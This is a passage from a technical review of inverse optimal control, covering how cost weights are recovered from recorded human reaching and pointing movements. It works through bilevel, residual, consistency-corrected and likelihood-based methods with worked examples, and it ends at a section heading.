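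The drawback of the single-level version is its size. It has about 1,200 unknowns for one two-joint reach and about 12,000 for ten different reaches, whereas a bilevel search over five weights has five in its outer loop. It is easier to solve than its size suggests, because each equation involves only a few neighbouring time steps and modern solvers exploit that structure.

Bečanović and colleagues tested the reformulation on a simulated arm with two links, each one metre long and weighing one kilogram. The arm started in an almost hanging position and reached a point in front of the body. They used the 120 samples and five cost terms already described. They then added Gaussian noise to the joint angles at 11 levels per joint, from 0.1° to 10°, and fitted each noisy recording separately from random initial weights.

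The single-level method took 0.549 seconds on average, about 15 times faster than the bilevel method, which took 8.240 seconds. The error in the recovered movement grew roughly in proportion to the noise. Large errors in the weights occurred at only a few noise levels. The median reported movement error was 2.37°, which occurred with noise of about 2.5° on one joint and 0.1° on the other. The paper's notation leaves it unclear whether this error is the distance to the true movement or to the noisy recording. The noisy recording seems more likely, because fitting five weights to 120 samples should average out much of the noise.

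The factor of 15 combines the gain from removing the inner loop with the gain from using exact derivatives. The single-level method used exact derivatives, while the bilevel method used a derivative-free outer search. The experiment didn't include a bilevel search with implicit derivatives, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the inner loop. The test was also easy. The same model generated the recordings and fitted them, so the cost terms were correct by construction. The dynamics were linear, three of the five cost terms were convex, and the only nonlinear constraint was that the hand finish at its goal. Bečanović and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave real human data for later work.

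### Searching the set of optimal movements

Most movements are not optimal for any choice of weights. The best fit is the movement closest to the recording among those that are, so the inverse problem is a projection onto the set of optimal movements. In the reaching example with targets at 2 and 4, a single θ always puts the second stop twice as far out as the first, so this set is the line y₂ = 2y₁. The observed stops (1.1, 1.9) lie off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.98, 1.96), which is the same as the earlier least-squares answer.

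Colombel, Daney and Charpillet used this idea in projected inverse optimal control, which takes the weights out of the search. They describe the set with the matrix J from the rank test. A movement can be optimal only if the null space of J contains a non-zero vector, which happens exactly when

det(JᵀJ) = 0.

The method looks for the closest movement that satisfies this equation and then reads the weights off the null space of J.

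Unfortunately, the solvers that should make the method fast fail on this equation. The determinant of JᵀJ is never negative, so it is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, and Dahmani and colleagues point out that its gradient therefore vanishes at every movement that satisfies the equation. Gradient-based solvers use a constraint's gradient to keep the constraint satisfied. At a solution, they also rely on a multiple of that gradient to balance the gradient of the mismatch with the recording.

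In the two-target example, the determinant is 64(y₂ − 2y₁)², and its gradient is zero everywhere on the line y₂ = 2y₁. At the nearest point, (0.98, 1.96), the gradient of the distance to the recording is not zero, so no multiple of the determinant's gradient can balance it. The solver's equations therefore have no solution there, even though the projection is well defined. Replacing the determinant constraint with y₂ − 2y₁ = 0 would fix this example, because y₂ − 2y₁ has a non-zero gradient, but a real movement has no such simple formula.

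The determinant is also slow to compute. According to Bečanović and colleagues, this forced the method's inventors to represent movements as low-degree polynomials, which restricts the shapes a fitted movement can take.

The Riemannian method of Dahmani and colleagues keeps the projection and discards the determinant. Under suitable conditions the optimal movements form a manifold, a smooth curve or surface that looks flat from close up. Seven cost terms whose weights sum to one have six free weights, so the manifold has six dimensions and the weights can serve as coordinates on it. Every movement the search tries is the solution of a forward problem, which keeps it on the manifold. The derivative that guides the search is

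dŝ/dγ = −N(NᵀMN)⁻¹NᵀJ_w B.

Here γ is the list of free weights and B describes how the full set of weights depends on it. J_w contains the slopes of the cost terms, and M is the curvature of the cost and constraints. The columns of N are the directions in which the movement can change without violating the equality constraints.

The reaching example, with weight γ on effort and 1 − γ on accuracy, has no constraints, and M is 2 and J_w B is 4. The derivative is therefore −2, which matches the direct solution y = 2 − 2γ. Because the stopping point y is now linear in γ, a single Gauss-Newton step from any starting value reaches γ = 0.5, which corresponds to θ = 1. The search over θ took three steps to get close.

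In practice, the Riemannian method is a bilevel search with implicit derivatives. The geometric analysis gives conditions under which those derivatives exist, and an engineer can test some of them during the computation by checking the rank of NᵀMN. The cost terms and constraints must be twice differentiable, and each optimal movement must determine its weights up to scale. If the model included the habit term, reaches to the target at 2 alone would not determine the weights up to scale.

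### A test on human pointing movements

Dahmani and colleagues compared their method with a derivative-free bilevel search on recordings of people pointing at a vertical bar. They used five movements by one randomly chosen person, one from each of five starting postures. They modelled the arm as two joints moving in a plane, with seven cost terms and limits on joint angles and torques. Each method had three minutes per movement.

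The Riemannian method took 26.7 seconds on average and the bilevel search took 100.2, nearly four times as long, but the times varied a lot, with standard deviations of 23.9 and 50.5 seconds. Accuracy was about the same in most cases, with average joint-angle errors of 4.2° and 4.4°. These averages appear to leave out the fifth posture, where the errors were 8.7° and 19.9°.

Dahmani and colleagues attribute the poor fit on the fifth posture to the choice of cost terms. That may explain why neither method fitted well, but it can't explain why the bilevel search did worse. Both methods minimised the same distance with the same terms, so the bilevel search could also have found the weights that gave an error of 8.7°. It must have got stuck at a local minimum or run out of time.

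Local minima may also have affected the result for the first posture, where the two methods gave different weights. For the other four movements, both methods found that distance to the bar dominated the cost. Five movements by one person are too few to show how often this happens. The fourfold gain can't be compared with the factor of 15 from the simulated arm, because the models, data and constraints were all different.

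### Walls and joint limits

Inequality constraints cause problems for all three accelerations. In the reaching example with a wall at 0.8, the predicted stop is 0.8 for every θ up to 1.5 and moves inwards only for larger θ. If the person stops at 0.7, which corresponds to θ = 1.86, and the search starts at θ = 0.5, the prediction is wrong but its derivative is zero, so a gradient method has no direction to move in. A derivative-free search could escape if one of its trial steps went past θ = 1.5.

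Dahmani and colleagues deal with this by adding a barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the hand nears the wall. In the example, the barrier is −τ ln(0.8 − y), where τ sets its strength. At θ = 0.5, a barrier with τ = 0.1 puts the predicted stop at 0.743 and gives a derivative of −0.043. With τ = 0.01, the stop moves to 0.794, closer to the true prediction, but the derivative shrinks to −0.006. An optimiser can start with a strong barrier and weaken it gradually, though the gradient becomes less useful as the prediction improves.

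In the single-level reformulation, every inequality adds an either-or condition. For the wall, either the hand is touching it or the multiplier is zero. Upper and lower torque limits on two joints over 120 time steps would add 480 such conditions. The result is a mathematical program with complementarity constraints. *Mathematical programs with complementarity constraints in the context of inverse optimal control* (Albrecht and Ulbrich, 2016) uses this formulation for locomotion. Such programs are hard for standard solvers, which rely on the slopes of the active constraints being independent. When the hand is against the wall, the slopes are not independent, because the equation μ(0.8 − y) = 0 has the same slope, up to scale, as the condition that the hand not pass the wall.

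Bečanović and colleagues excluded inequality constraints from their method. They argue that people rarely operate at their limits in ordinary movements, so the constraints seldom matter when analysing those movements. This is reasonable for a free reach, but less convincing for someone lifting a heavy box or working in a narrow gap beside a robot, where the constraints are also most relevant to safety. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports that safety-preserving inequality constraints have only recently attracted interest in inverse reinforcement learning.

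Measurement noise makes the problem worse. If a person with θ = 1 stops at the wall but the sensor reads 0.78, least squares returns θ = 1.56, a value for which the wall would have no effect. If the sensor reads 0.81, every θ from 0 to 1.5 fits equally well.

### Solutions that are not minima

The single-level method can also return weights under which the fitted movement is not the best one, because the KKT equations hold at maxima and saddle points as well as minima. In the reaching example with the habit term, the weights (1, 1, −3) satisfy the stationarity condition at y = 1, so they fit an observed stop there perfectly. But with these weights the cost curves downwards, which makes y = 1 the worst place to stop. A robot that planned with them would move as far from that point as it could.

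Non-negative weights prevent this in the example, but not for an arm, whose costs and constraints can curve in both directions even when every weight is positive. In the lecture slides *MPECs*, Nurkanović notes that when the inner problem is non-convex, the complementarity form is only a relaxation of the original problem, so it admits extra solutions. Bečanović and colleagues found none in their simulations but warn that more complex problems may produce them. They expect human recordings to help, since real movements tend to lie near minima and the method looks for a fit close to the recording.

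A good starting point also helps the joint search, so their algorithm first solves the forward problem at the initial weights to get an optimal movement and matching multipliers. The search may still end at a movement that isn't optimal. An engineer can check by solving the forward problem again with the final weights, starting from a movement slightly displaced from the fitted one, because a solver started exactly at a maximum may stay there. If the new movement differs from the fitted one, the engineer should not trust the weights. Even if the two match, the fit may be only a local minimum of the outer problem, so it is worth repeating it from several sets of initial weights and keeping the result with the smallest error.

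## Minimising violations of the optimality conditions

Unlike the methods in the previous section, this approach fits the weights without computing a predicted movement. It substitutes the recorded movement directly into the optimality conditions and chooses the weights that minimise the residual, which is the amount by which the movement violates those conditions.

In the reaching example, the optimality condition is 2θy + 2(y − a) = 0. If the person stops at 1.1 for a target at 2, the left-hand side is 2.2θ − 1.8, which is zero at θ = 0.82. If the person stops at 0.9 on another reach, it is 1.8θ − 2.2, and no single θ makes both zero. The sum of their squares is smallest at θ = 0.98. This takes one line of algebra and no forward solve, because both expressions are linear in θ. However, the average stop is exactly 1, so matching the average would give θ = 1, a small discrepancy that becomes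 a serious error with noisier recordings.

### Least squares for weights and multipliers

For a body with dynamics and joint limits, the multipliers are unknown too. The residual of demonstration i is

rᵢ = Aᵢw + Bᵢνᵢ + Gᵢμᵢ,

where the columns of Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Gᵢ hold the slopes of the cost terms, the dynamics and the limits at the recorded movement. These are the columns of the matrix in the rank test. All demonstrations share the weights w, but each has its own multipliers νᵢ and μᵢ. The method minimises Σᵢ‖rᵢ‖² subject to three requirements:

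- the multipliers μᵢ are non-negative;
- μᵢ is zero for every limit that the recording does not touch;
- the weights obey a scale rule, such as summing to one, to rule out the all-zero cost.

This problem is convex if the cost is linear in its weights and the scale rule is linear. It remains convex even when the dynamics are nonlinear and the forward problem has many local minima, because substituting the recording turns all the slopes into fixed numbers. The either-or conditions that complicate the single-level reformulation also disappear, since the recording shows which limits the person touched. An unknown inside a cost term, such as the exponent on effort, would usually make the problem nonconvex.

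Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd proposed this approach for convex optimisation problems in *Imputing a convex objective function* (2011). Englert, Vien and Toussaint applied it to robot manipulation with constraints in *Inverse KKT* (2017). Johnson and colleagues derived a continuous-time version, in which the multipliers for the dynamics become a function of time called the costate. Minimising the total squared residual is then a standard control problem. This requires integrating a matrix differential equation once and solving a small least-squares problem, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

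On noise-free recordings, their weight errors were between 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, far smaller than those of the derivative-free bilevel search. When they added an unknown component to the true cost, the advantage remained for small perturbations but disappeared for large ones. Their derivation assumes perfect observations and no limits on states or actions.

The residual method can also use part of a movement. Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2019), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, rely on Bellman's principle that any piece of an optimal movement is optimal between its own endpoints. They constrain the modelled segment to end where the recorded one did, because otherwise the fit treats the end of the segment as the end of the task. On a simulated pendulum, about half a second of data was enough to recover the cost with this constraint,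 while the fit without it was still wrong after 1,000 seconds. An engineer can therefore use the parts of a recording where the person was following a plan and leave out those where they were reacting to a surprise.

Menner and colleagues also used the multipliers to find unknown limits. They treated the edges of the recorded data as candidate limits and kept those with large multipliers. In the pendulum simulation, this correctly identified a torque limit of 5 Nm from segments in which the torque reached it.

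### Linear programmes from the Bellman equation

For step-by-step decisions, the optimality conditions come from the Bellman equation. Let V(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards, ℓ(x, a) the cost of taking action a there, and γ the discount factor. The Bellman gap is

h(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) + γE[V(next state)] − V(x),

which is the extra cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Behaviour is optimal if the gap is never negative and is zero for the actions that the person takes. Both conditions are linear in ℓ and V, so a linear programme can find costs that satisfy them.

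Ng and Russell's programme applies this to a finite set of states with a known policy. Suppose the cost depends only on the state, and write it as a vector c. The policy then determines V, which leaves inequalities in the cost alone:

(P_a − P_π)(I − γP_π)⁻¹c ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_a and P_π hold the probabilities of moving between states under action a and under the person's policy, and I is the identity matrix.

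Suppose a hand is either at the target or away from it, and can stay or move. The person moves to the target and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the total cost is 10c_target from the target and c_away + 9c_target from elsewhere. The inequalities reduce to c_away ≥ c_target, so even someone who knows the full policy can infer only that being away costs at least as much as being at the target. Among the costs that satisfy this condition, Ng and Russell favour those that make the person's action better than the next-best one by a wide margin, with a penalty on large values. If costs must lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is small, this gives c_away = 1 and c_target = 0, but the size of that difference comes from the selection rule rather than the person's behaviour.

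In continuous spaces there are infinitely many inequalities. Kamoutsi and colleagues write the cost and V as weighted sums of chosen functions, then impose the inequalities only at randomly sampled pairs of states and actions. A general theorem on sampled convex programmes shows how many pairs are enough. With d unknowns,

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

samples ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that a fresh pair violates its inequality with probability at most ε. For 50 unknowns, ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, that is about 11,400 samples. This limits how often violations occur but not how large they are. Ruling out a large violation in a small region takes many more samples as the number of state variables grows.

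### Linear dynamics with quadratic costs

If the next state is Ax + Bu and the cost per step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the function V has the form xᵀPx and the best action is u = Kx for some matrix K, called the gain. The optimality conditions become

(R + BᵀPB)K = −BᵀPA,

P = Q + KᵀRK + (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK).

An observer can estimate K by regressing recorded actions on recorded states. With K and R given, both equations are linear in P and Q. If Q is required to be positive semidefinite, finding P and Q is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

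In a one-dimensional system with A = B = R = 1, if a person's gain is −0.618, the gain condition gives P = 1.618 and the other equation then gives Q = 1. But the observer had to choose R, and R = 2 would have given Q = 2. With several states, the ambiguity goes beyond scale. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, note that infinitely many pairs of P and Q fit when there are fewer independent actions than states. They therefore look for a Q that reproduces the person's gain, without claiming that it is the person's own.

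An estimated gain may not satisfy the optimality conditions exactly for any P and Q, so the method minimises the squared violations, which keeps the problem convex. A data-driven version replaces A and B with a matrix regressed from the robot's states and actions. With noise-free and sufficiently varied data, it is equivalent to the version with known dynamics. The usual quadratic cost cannot represent every gain that stabilises a robot whose dynamics differ from the person's, so for such robots the method adds a cost term that couples states and actions. The test used a simulated power system, not human movement. One simplified form of the programme, which eliminates Q, needs correcting before use. As printed, its matrix inequality forces Q to be zero or negative, which rules out even the one-dimensional example.

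### Why noise favours flat costs

The residual in the reaching example factorises:

2θy + 2(y − a) = 2(1 + θ) × (y − a/(1 + θ)).

The factor 2(1 + θ) is the curvature of the cost, and the other factor is the prediction error. A small residual can therefore come from a good prediction or a flat cost. With perfect data, the true θ makes the prediction error zero, so the curvature doesn't matter. With noisy data, the prediction error cannot be zero for every stop, so the fit can reduce the residual by flattening the cost, even if the predictions get worse.

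Minimising the sum of squared residuals over many reaches gives

θ = a × mean(y)/mean(y²) − 1.

Suppose the true stop is 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. As the number of reaches grows, mean(y) tends to 1 but mean(y²) tends to 1 + 0.25, because positive and negative errors do not cancel once squared. The estimate therefore tends to 2/1.25 − 1 = 0.6 instead of the true weight, 1, so the estimator is inconsistent: adding demonstrations does not correct the error. At θ = 0.6 the predicted stop is 1.25 instead of 1, yet the mean squared residual is 3.2, lower than the value of 4 at the true weight.

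The size and direction of the bias depend on the scale rule. The table gives the limit for the same noisy stops under four versions of the cost, with the weights converted back to the original θ.

| Cost | Curvature | θ tends to | Predicted stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| θy² + (y − a)² | 2(1 + θ) | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| y² + w(y − a)² | 2(1 + w) | 1.67 | 0.75 |
| γy² + (1 − γ)(y − a)² | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
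| ½γy² + (1 − γ)(y − a)² | 2 − γ | 1.18 | 0.92 |

Fixing the effort weight at 1 reverses the bias, because reducing the weight on accuracy then flattens the cost. Making the weights sum to one removes the bias, because the cost then has the same curvature for every γ. But this is a coincidence of the example, and the bias returns if effort is written as ½y², a common convention.

For a whole movement, the residual is approximately a matrix of curvatures times the difference between the recorded and predicted movements. This is exact for linear dynamics and quadratic costs without limits. Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, proved that in this case the true weights do not, in general, minimise the expected squared residual. Nguyen and Dao's gain condition has the same structure, where R + BᵀPB is the curvature and the error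 in the gain replaces the prediction error.

Small noise in the stopping points has little effect. With a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the estimate tends to 0.995. Cost terms that depend on rates of change are far more sensitive to noise. A smooth 60° reach lasting 1.2 seconds has a peak jerk of about 2,100°/s³. If a camera samples it 100 times a second with independent errors of 0.1°, jerk computed from successive differences has an error of about 450,000°/s³. The noise then dominates the jerk column of the residual, and the fit will tend to reduce the weight on jerk whatever the person was doing. This probably helps to explain the large errors that Colombel and colleagues found at 0.1°. Filtering the recording first reduces the problem but also alters the recorded movement.

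Averaging repeated reaches before computing the residual would remove the bias in the reaching example, since it gives the same estimate as matching the average stopping point. This works only when the repeats share the same start and goal, and it is exact only when the slopes are linear in the movement. Dividing each residual by the curvature at the previous estimate doesn't remove the bias here, because it multiplies every residual by the same number and leaves the estimate at 0.6.

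### Estimating the intended movement as well

A more general fix is to estimate the noise-free movement along with the weights, as the single-level reformulation does, using a noise model to set how much each deviation from the recordings counts. Flattening the cost function then no longer improves the fit, because its curvature does not appear in those deviations. However, this makes the problem non-convex.

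Menner and Zeilinger derived this repair from maximum likelihood. They assumed that the recorded actions have Gaussian noise around the optimal ones and, in their fullest version, that the recorded starting state is also noisy. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs without limits, they proved that the expected log-likelihood is highest at the true weights or any positive multiple of them. A simpler version treats the recorded starting state as exact and has this property only if that state is correct.

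Limits make the search combinatorial. If each of ten actions can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or at neither, there are 59,049 combinations. Menner and Zeilinger first fit the data with no active limits. Then, ignoring the cost function, they compute for each limit the highest likelihood of any movement that touches it. If this upper bound is no better than the likelihood of the fit they already have, they discard the limit. They rank the remaining combinations by the same kind of bound and stop searching when no remaining bound beats the best fit.

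Menner and Zeilinger compared the methods on two simulated systems with two states, one bounded action and a horizon of ten steps. On the linear system, median times were 0.148 seconds for the convex residual method, 1.19 seconds for maximum likelihood with an exact starting state and 3.07 seconds with an uncertain one. On the nonlinear system, they were 0.142, 0.584 and 1.44 seconds. As noise increased, the likelihood methods predicted the actions more accurately than the residual method. These problems are much smaller than those involving an arm, and the number of combinations could grow quickly with more joints.

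Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, connected the bias to a standard problem in statistics. Ordinary regression assumes that only the outcome is noisy. Here the outcome is always zero, and the noise is in the slopes that multiply the unknown weights. They offer two estimators:

- Total least squares needs no particular noise distribution. It alternates between estimating the noise covariance and finding the closest movement that satisfies the optimality conditions.
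- The Bayesian estimator assumes a known type of noise, such as Gaussian, and puts prior distributions on the weights and the movement. It uses random sampling to estimate the covariance and find a good starting point, then optimises.

The Bayesian estimator and total least squares are both consistent for linear dynamics, quadratic cost terms, linear limits and zero-mean noise, provided the solver finds the global minimum. In a simulation of a steered vehicle with true weights between 3 and 10, the error in the weights at the lowest noise level was 3.20 for the residual method, 0.29 for the Bayesian estimator and 0.10 for total least squares. The Bayesian estimator took 110.1 seconds per experiment and total least squares took 52.2 seconds, with a horizon of only ten steps. Rickenbach and colleagues had to tune the solver separately for each experiment, and they suggest that a better solver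 could cut these times considerably.

The vehicle's dynamics are nonlinear, so the consistency theorems don't cover this test. The residual method's error stayed near 3.2 when the noise quadrupled, whereas the bias in the reaching example grows with the noise. The bias may already have reached its maximum, or something else may have contributed to the error.

### When noise hides a limit

Noise can also make a limit seem inactive, as when the wall stops the hand at 0.8 but the sensor reads 0.78. The residual method then sets the wall's multiplier to zero. With continuous noise, the sensor has zero probability of reading exactly 0.8, so a test for exact contact would fail in every recording. Counting readings beyond the wall as contact is a simple remedy, but it doesn't help with readings that fall short.

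*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* replaces the wall with a penalty ρ × max(0, y − 0.8). If ρ is large enough, the best movement is the same as with the wall. The slope of the penalty jumps from 0 to ρ at the wall, and averaging over Gaussian noise smooths the jump. If the average reading is 0.78 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope is 0.34ρ, so the wall can still explain part of the stop. The size of the noise determines the amount of smoothing, and the problem remains a convex least-squares fit.

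The table gives the average error in the weights over ten trials, each with ten demonstrations and noise of 5% of the mean action. The true weights are between 3 and 10.

| Simulated system | Strict test for contact | Readings beyond the limit count as contact | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mass on a spring | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Pendulum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Steered vehicle | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

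The simple remedy is enough for the mass on a spring, but the smoothed penalty is far better on the other two systems. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because the penalty method also averages the slopes over all ten demonstrations before squaring, which reduces the flat-cost bias too. The other two methods square each demonstration's residual separately.

With noise-free data, the exact penalty provably gives the same weights as the ordinary residual method. There is no such guarantee with noise, and the paper acknowledges that its least-squares estimate is still biased in general. The smoothing also requires linear limits, an estimate of the noise covariance, and a hand-chosen threshold for when a limit is far enough away to ignore.

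### A consistent convex method for nonlinear systems

The 0.6 in the reaching example comes entirely from the excess in mean(y²). An observer who knows that the noise variance is 0.25 can subtract it and get 2/(1.25 − 0.25) − 1 = 1 without estimating the movement. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) builds a general method on this kind of correction.

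One method minimises the average Bellman gap over the person's states and actions, while keeping the gap non-negative everywhere. Requiring the gap's integral over all states and actions to be at least 1 rules out the all-zero cost. The method approximates the gap and the value function V with polynomials, so the average gap depends on the recordings only through moments, which are averages of products of states and actions, such as mean(y²). Because the noise is independent of the movement and has a known distribution, each recorded moment is a known linear combination of true moments, and solving a set of linear equations recovers the true moments. The dynamics provide further equations, since the moments at one step constrain those at the next.

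Every stage is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is consistent as the number of demonstrations and the degree of the polynomials increase. The proof assumes known dynamics, bounded states and actions, and recordings that cover the states the person would visit over an unlimited time.

The amount of computation depends on the number of moments. A two-joint arm has six variables (four for the state and two torques), which gives 924 products of degree six or less. A seven-joint arm has 21 variables and 296,010 such products. The method is therefore better suited to small systems, unless there is further structure to exploit.

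It also depends on the right noise model. If the observer in the reaching example assumed a variance of 0.2 instead of 0.25, the corrected estimate would tend to 0.90. A sensor's manufacturer can supply its noise distribution, but the method also assumes that the person being measured acts optimally. If the sensor accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.25 variance and the rest is the person's variability, subtracting the sensor noise moves the estimate only from 0.6 to 0.67.

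## Computing or approximating the likelihood of a demonstration

Sensor noise explains only part of the scatter in a person's movements. The Boltzmann model covers the rest, because it gives every possible movement a probability. The natural estimate of the weights is then the one that makes the recorded movements most probable. With β absorbed into the weights, so that β = 1 in the reaching example, the log-likelihood of a demonstration s is

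log p(s | w) = −C(s, w) − log Z(w).

Evaluating C takes one pass through the recording, so nearly all the computing time goes on the partition function Z.

### Observed minus expected cost terms

Write the cost as the weighted sum Σ wₖΦₖ(s), where Φₖ(s) is the value of the k-th cost term for movement s. The derivative of log Z with respect to one weight is

∂log Z/∂wₖ = (1/Z) ∫ −Φₖ(s′) exp(−C(s′, w)) ds′ = −E[Φₖ],

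because exp(−C)/Z is the probability that the model gives to each movement. The gradient of the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the demonstrations, is therefore

(observed average of Φₖ) − (expected value of Φₖ under the model).

If the person uses more torque than the model predicts, the search lowers the weight on torque. The search stops when the observed average of every feature equals its expected value under the model.

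In the reaching example, the only free weight is θ, which multiplies y². Under the model, the expected value of y² is the squared mean plus the variance, (a/(1 + θ))² + 1/(2(1 + θ)). Suppose again that the stops average 1 with a variance of 0.25, so the observed average of y² is 1.25. At θ = 0.6, the residual method's estimate, the expected value is 1.875, so the gradient is −0.625 and θ increases. At θ = 1, the expected value is 1.25, which matches the observed average. The variance of 0.25 that biased the residual method does not bias this estimate, because the expected value also includes the variance.

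Many distributions over movements match the observed average of each cost term. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is named for choosing the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, which has the Boltzmann form. Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning's *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a draft textbook chapter, points out that matching the average of each term also matches the average of any weighted sum of them. A robot that follows the fitted distribution therefore incurs the same average cost as the person under the person's true cost, even if the fitted weights are wrong, provided the true cost is a weighted sum of the same terms.

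The second derivatives of log Z are the variances and covariances of the cost terms under the model, so the negative log-likelihood is convex in the weights and any local minimum is also a global minimum. The expected value of the cost terms is hard to compute because it is an average over all possible movements and changes whenever the weights change.

### Soft value iteration

When the states and actions are few, a backward recursion gives the exact expected values. Ordinary value iteration starts at the end of the task and works out the lowest remaining cost from every state. Soft value iteration replaces the minimum with a soft minimum, −log Σ exp(−Q), which also counts the costlier actions but gives them less influence. For a task of T steps in which action u takes state x to f(x, u), the steps are:

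1. Set V_T(x) to the cost of ending in state x.
2. Working backwards from t = T − 1, compute Q_t(x, u) = cost(x, u) + V_{t+1}(f(x, u)) for every state and action.
3. Set V_t(x) = −log Σ_u exp(−Q_t(x, u)).
4. Compute the probability of each action, p_t(u | x) = exp(V_t(x) − Q_t(x, u)).
5. Starting from the recorded initial state, carry the probabilities forwards and add up the expected cost terms.

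The value V₀ at the initial state is −log Z. If the dynamics are random, step 2 averages V over the possible next states.

Suppose the hand starts at 0 and takes two steps. At each step, it either stays or moves one unit towards the target at 2. The usual cost with θ = 1 applies at the end, so stops at 0, 1 and 2 cost 4, 2 and 4. After the first step, the hand is at 0 or 1. From either position, one option leads to a cost of 2 and the other to 4, so V₁ = −log(e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 1.87. Going back one more step gives V₀ = 1.18. Listing all four movements gives the same result, since Z = 2e⁻² + 2e⁻⁴ = 0.307 and −log Z = 1.18. For 120 steps, listing would cover about 10³⁶ movements, but the recursion needs at most 121 positions × 2 actions × 120 steps, or about 29,000 updates.

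The recursion removes the exponential growth in computation with the length of the task, but not with the number of joints. Byravan, Monfort and colleagues note in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* that the work is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps. With 20 cells for each angle and each velocity, a two-link arm has 20⁴ = 160,000 states, which is manageable. An eight-link arm has 20¹⁶, or about 6.6 × 10²⁰. Storing one eight-byte number for each state would take about five billion terabytes, and the recursion has to run again after every change in the weights.

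Linear dynamics with a quadratic cost are an exception. V is then a quadratic function at every step, so the recursion can update a few small matrices instead of a table. The model's distribution over actions is Gaussian, and Z has a closed form.

### A Gaussian centred near the demonstration

For other systems, *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) treats the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic near the demonstration. It uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution with the Gaussian whose log-probability has the same slope and curvature at one point.

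Let r(u) be the total reward, or minus the total cost, of a movement with actions u. The probability of the recorded actions is exp(r(u)) divided by the integral of exp(r(ũ)) over all alternatives ũ. With δ = ũ − u, a second-order expansion gives

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + δᵀg + ½δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of r and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, both at the recorded actions. The factor exp(r(u)) now appears above and below the line and cancels. Completing the square turns the exponent that remains into

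½(δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(δ + H⁻¹g) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

The first part integrates to (2π)^(d/2) |−H|^(−½), where d is the number of action variables. Taking logarithms gives

L = ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½log|−H| − (d/2)log 2π.

Everything in this formula comes from the recording, so the method never solves the forward problem. The textbook version of the Laplace approximation in Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning instead expands around the most probable movement, which has to be found first.

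In the reaching example, take y = 1.5 and θ = 1. The gradient of the reward is −(2θy + 2(y − a)) = −2 and the second derivative is −2(1 + θ) = −4. The formula gives a log-likelihood of −0.5 + 0.693 − 0.919 = −0.726. The exact calculation gives the same value because the cost is quadratic. The stop has a cost of 2.5 and log Z is −1.774, so the exact log-likelihood is −2.5 + 1.774 = −0.726.

The term ½gᵀH⁻¹g is the negative of the estimated amount by which the person could have lowered the cost by moving to the nearby optimum. Here that amount is 0.5, since the stop at 1 costs 2. The log-determinant counteracts the flattening that biased the residual method, because a flat cost has a small |−H|, which lowers L. A flat cost spreads the probability over more movements and leaves less for the one the person made.

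For the noisy stops with mean 1 and variance 0.25, L averages −0.726 at θ = 1 and −0.837 at θ = 0.6. The gradient term averages −0.5 at both values, so the difference comes from the log-determinant. Without the log-determinant, the best value would be θ = 0.79. The log-determinant's correction is exact here because the scatter matches β = 1, and a wrong β would bias it.

If the cost is linear in its weights, L is concave wherever −H is positive definite, so any local maximum the search finds there is the highest point in that region. Outside that region, the demonstration lies in a valley or on a saddle of the reward, and the Gaussian does not exist. In the example with the habit term, the weights (1, 1, −3) satisfied the KKT equations at the worst possible stop. This method cannot return those weights, because they make −H equal to −2, whose logarithm is undefined.

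Starting weights that make −H positive definite for every demonstration can be difficult to find for a robot arm. Levine and Koltun add an artificial term that supplies curvature but no gradient, and double its weight until the condition holds. They then reduce that weight gradually to zero during the search, since removing the term too fast makes the calculation unstable.

### From cubic to linear time

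The number of action variables, d, is the number of time steps times the number of torques, so an arm with seven torques and 100 time steps has d = 700. H has few zeros because an early torque affects every later state, so solving for H⁻¹g takes work proportional to d³. A recording ten times as long would take a thousand times as long to process.

Levine and Koltun reduce this by splitting H with the chain rule:

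H = H̃ + JĤJᵀ + (curvature of the dynamics × slope of the reward).

H̃ and Ĥ hold the second derivatives of the reward with respect to actions and states, respectively, and J describes how each state responds to each action. The reward at each instant depends only on the current state and action, so H̃ and Ĥ have small blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. J is triangular because actions cannot affect earlier states, and each of its blocks can be computed by multiplying a neighbouring block by the linearised dynamics.

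Dropping the last part means treating the dynamics as linear around the demonstration. One backward and one forward pass through time then solve the system block by block, so processing time grows in proportion to the demonstration's length. In Levine and Koltun's experiments, the direct and linear-time versions gave similar results, and they consider the direct version quite feasible for demonstrations of moderate length. Implementations of the linear-time version should use the corrected formula for J, because Levine and Koltun have published an erratum to its indexing.

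### Tests on arms, navigation and driving

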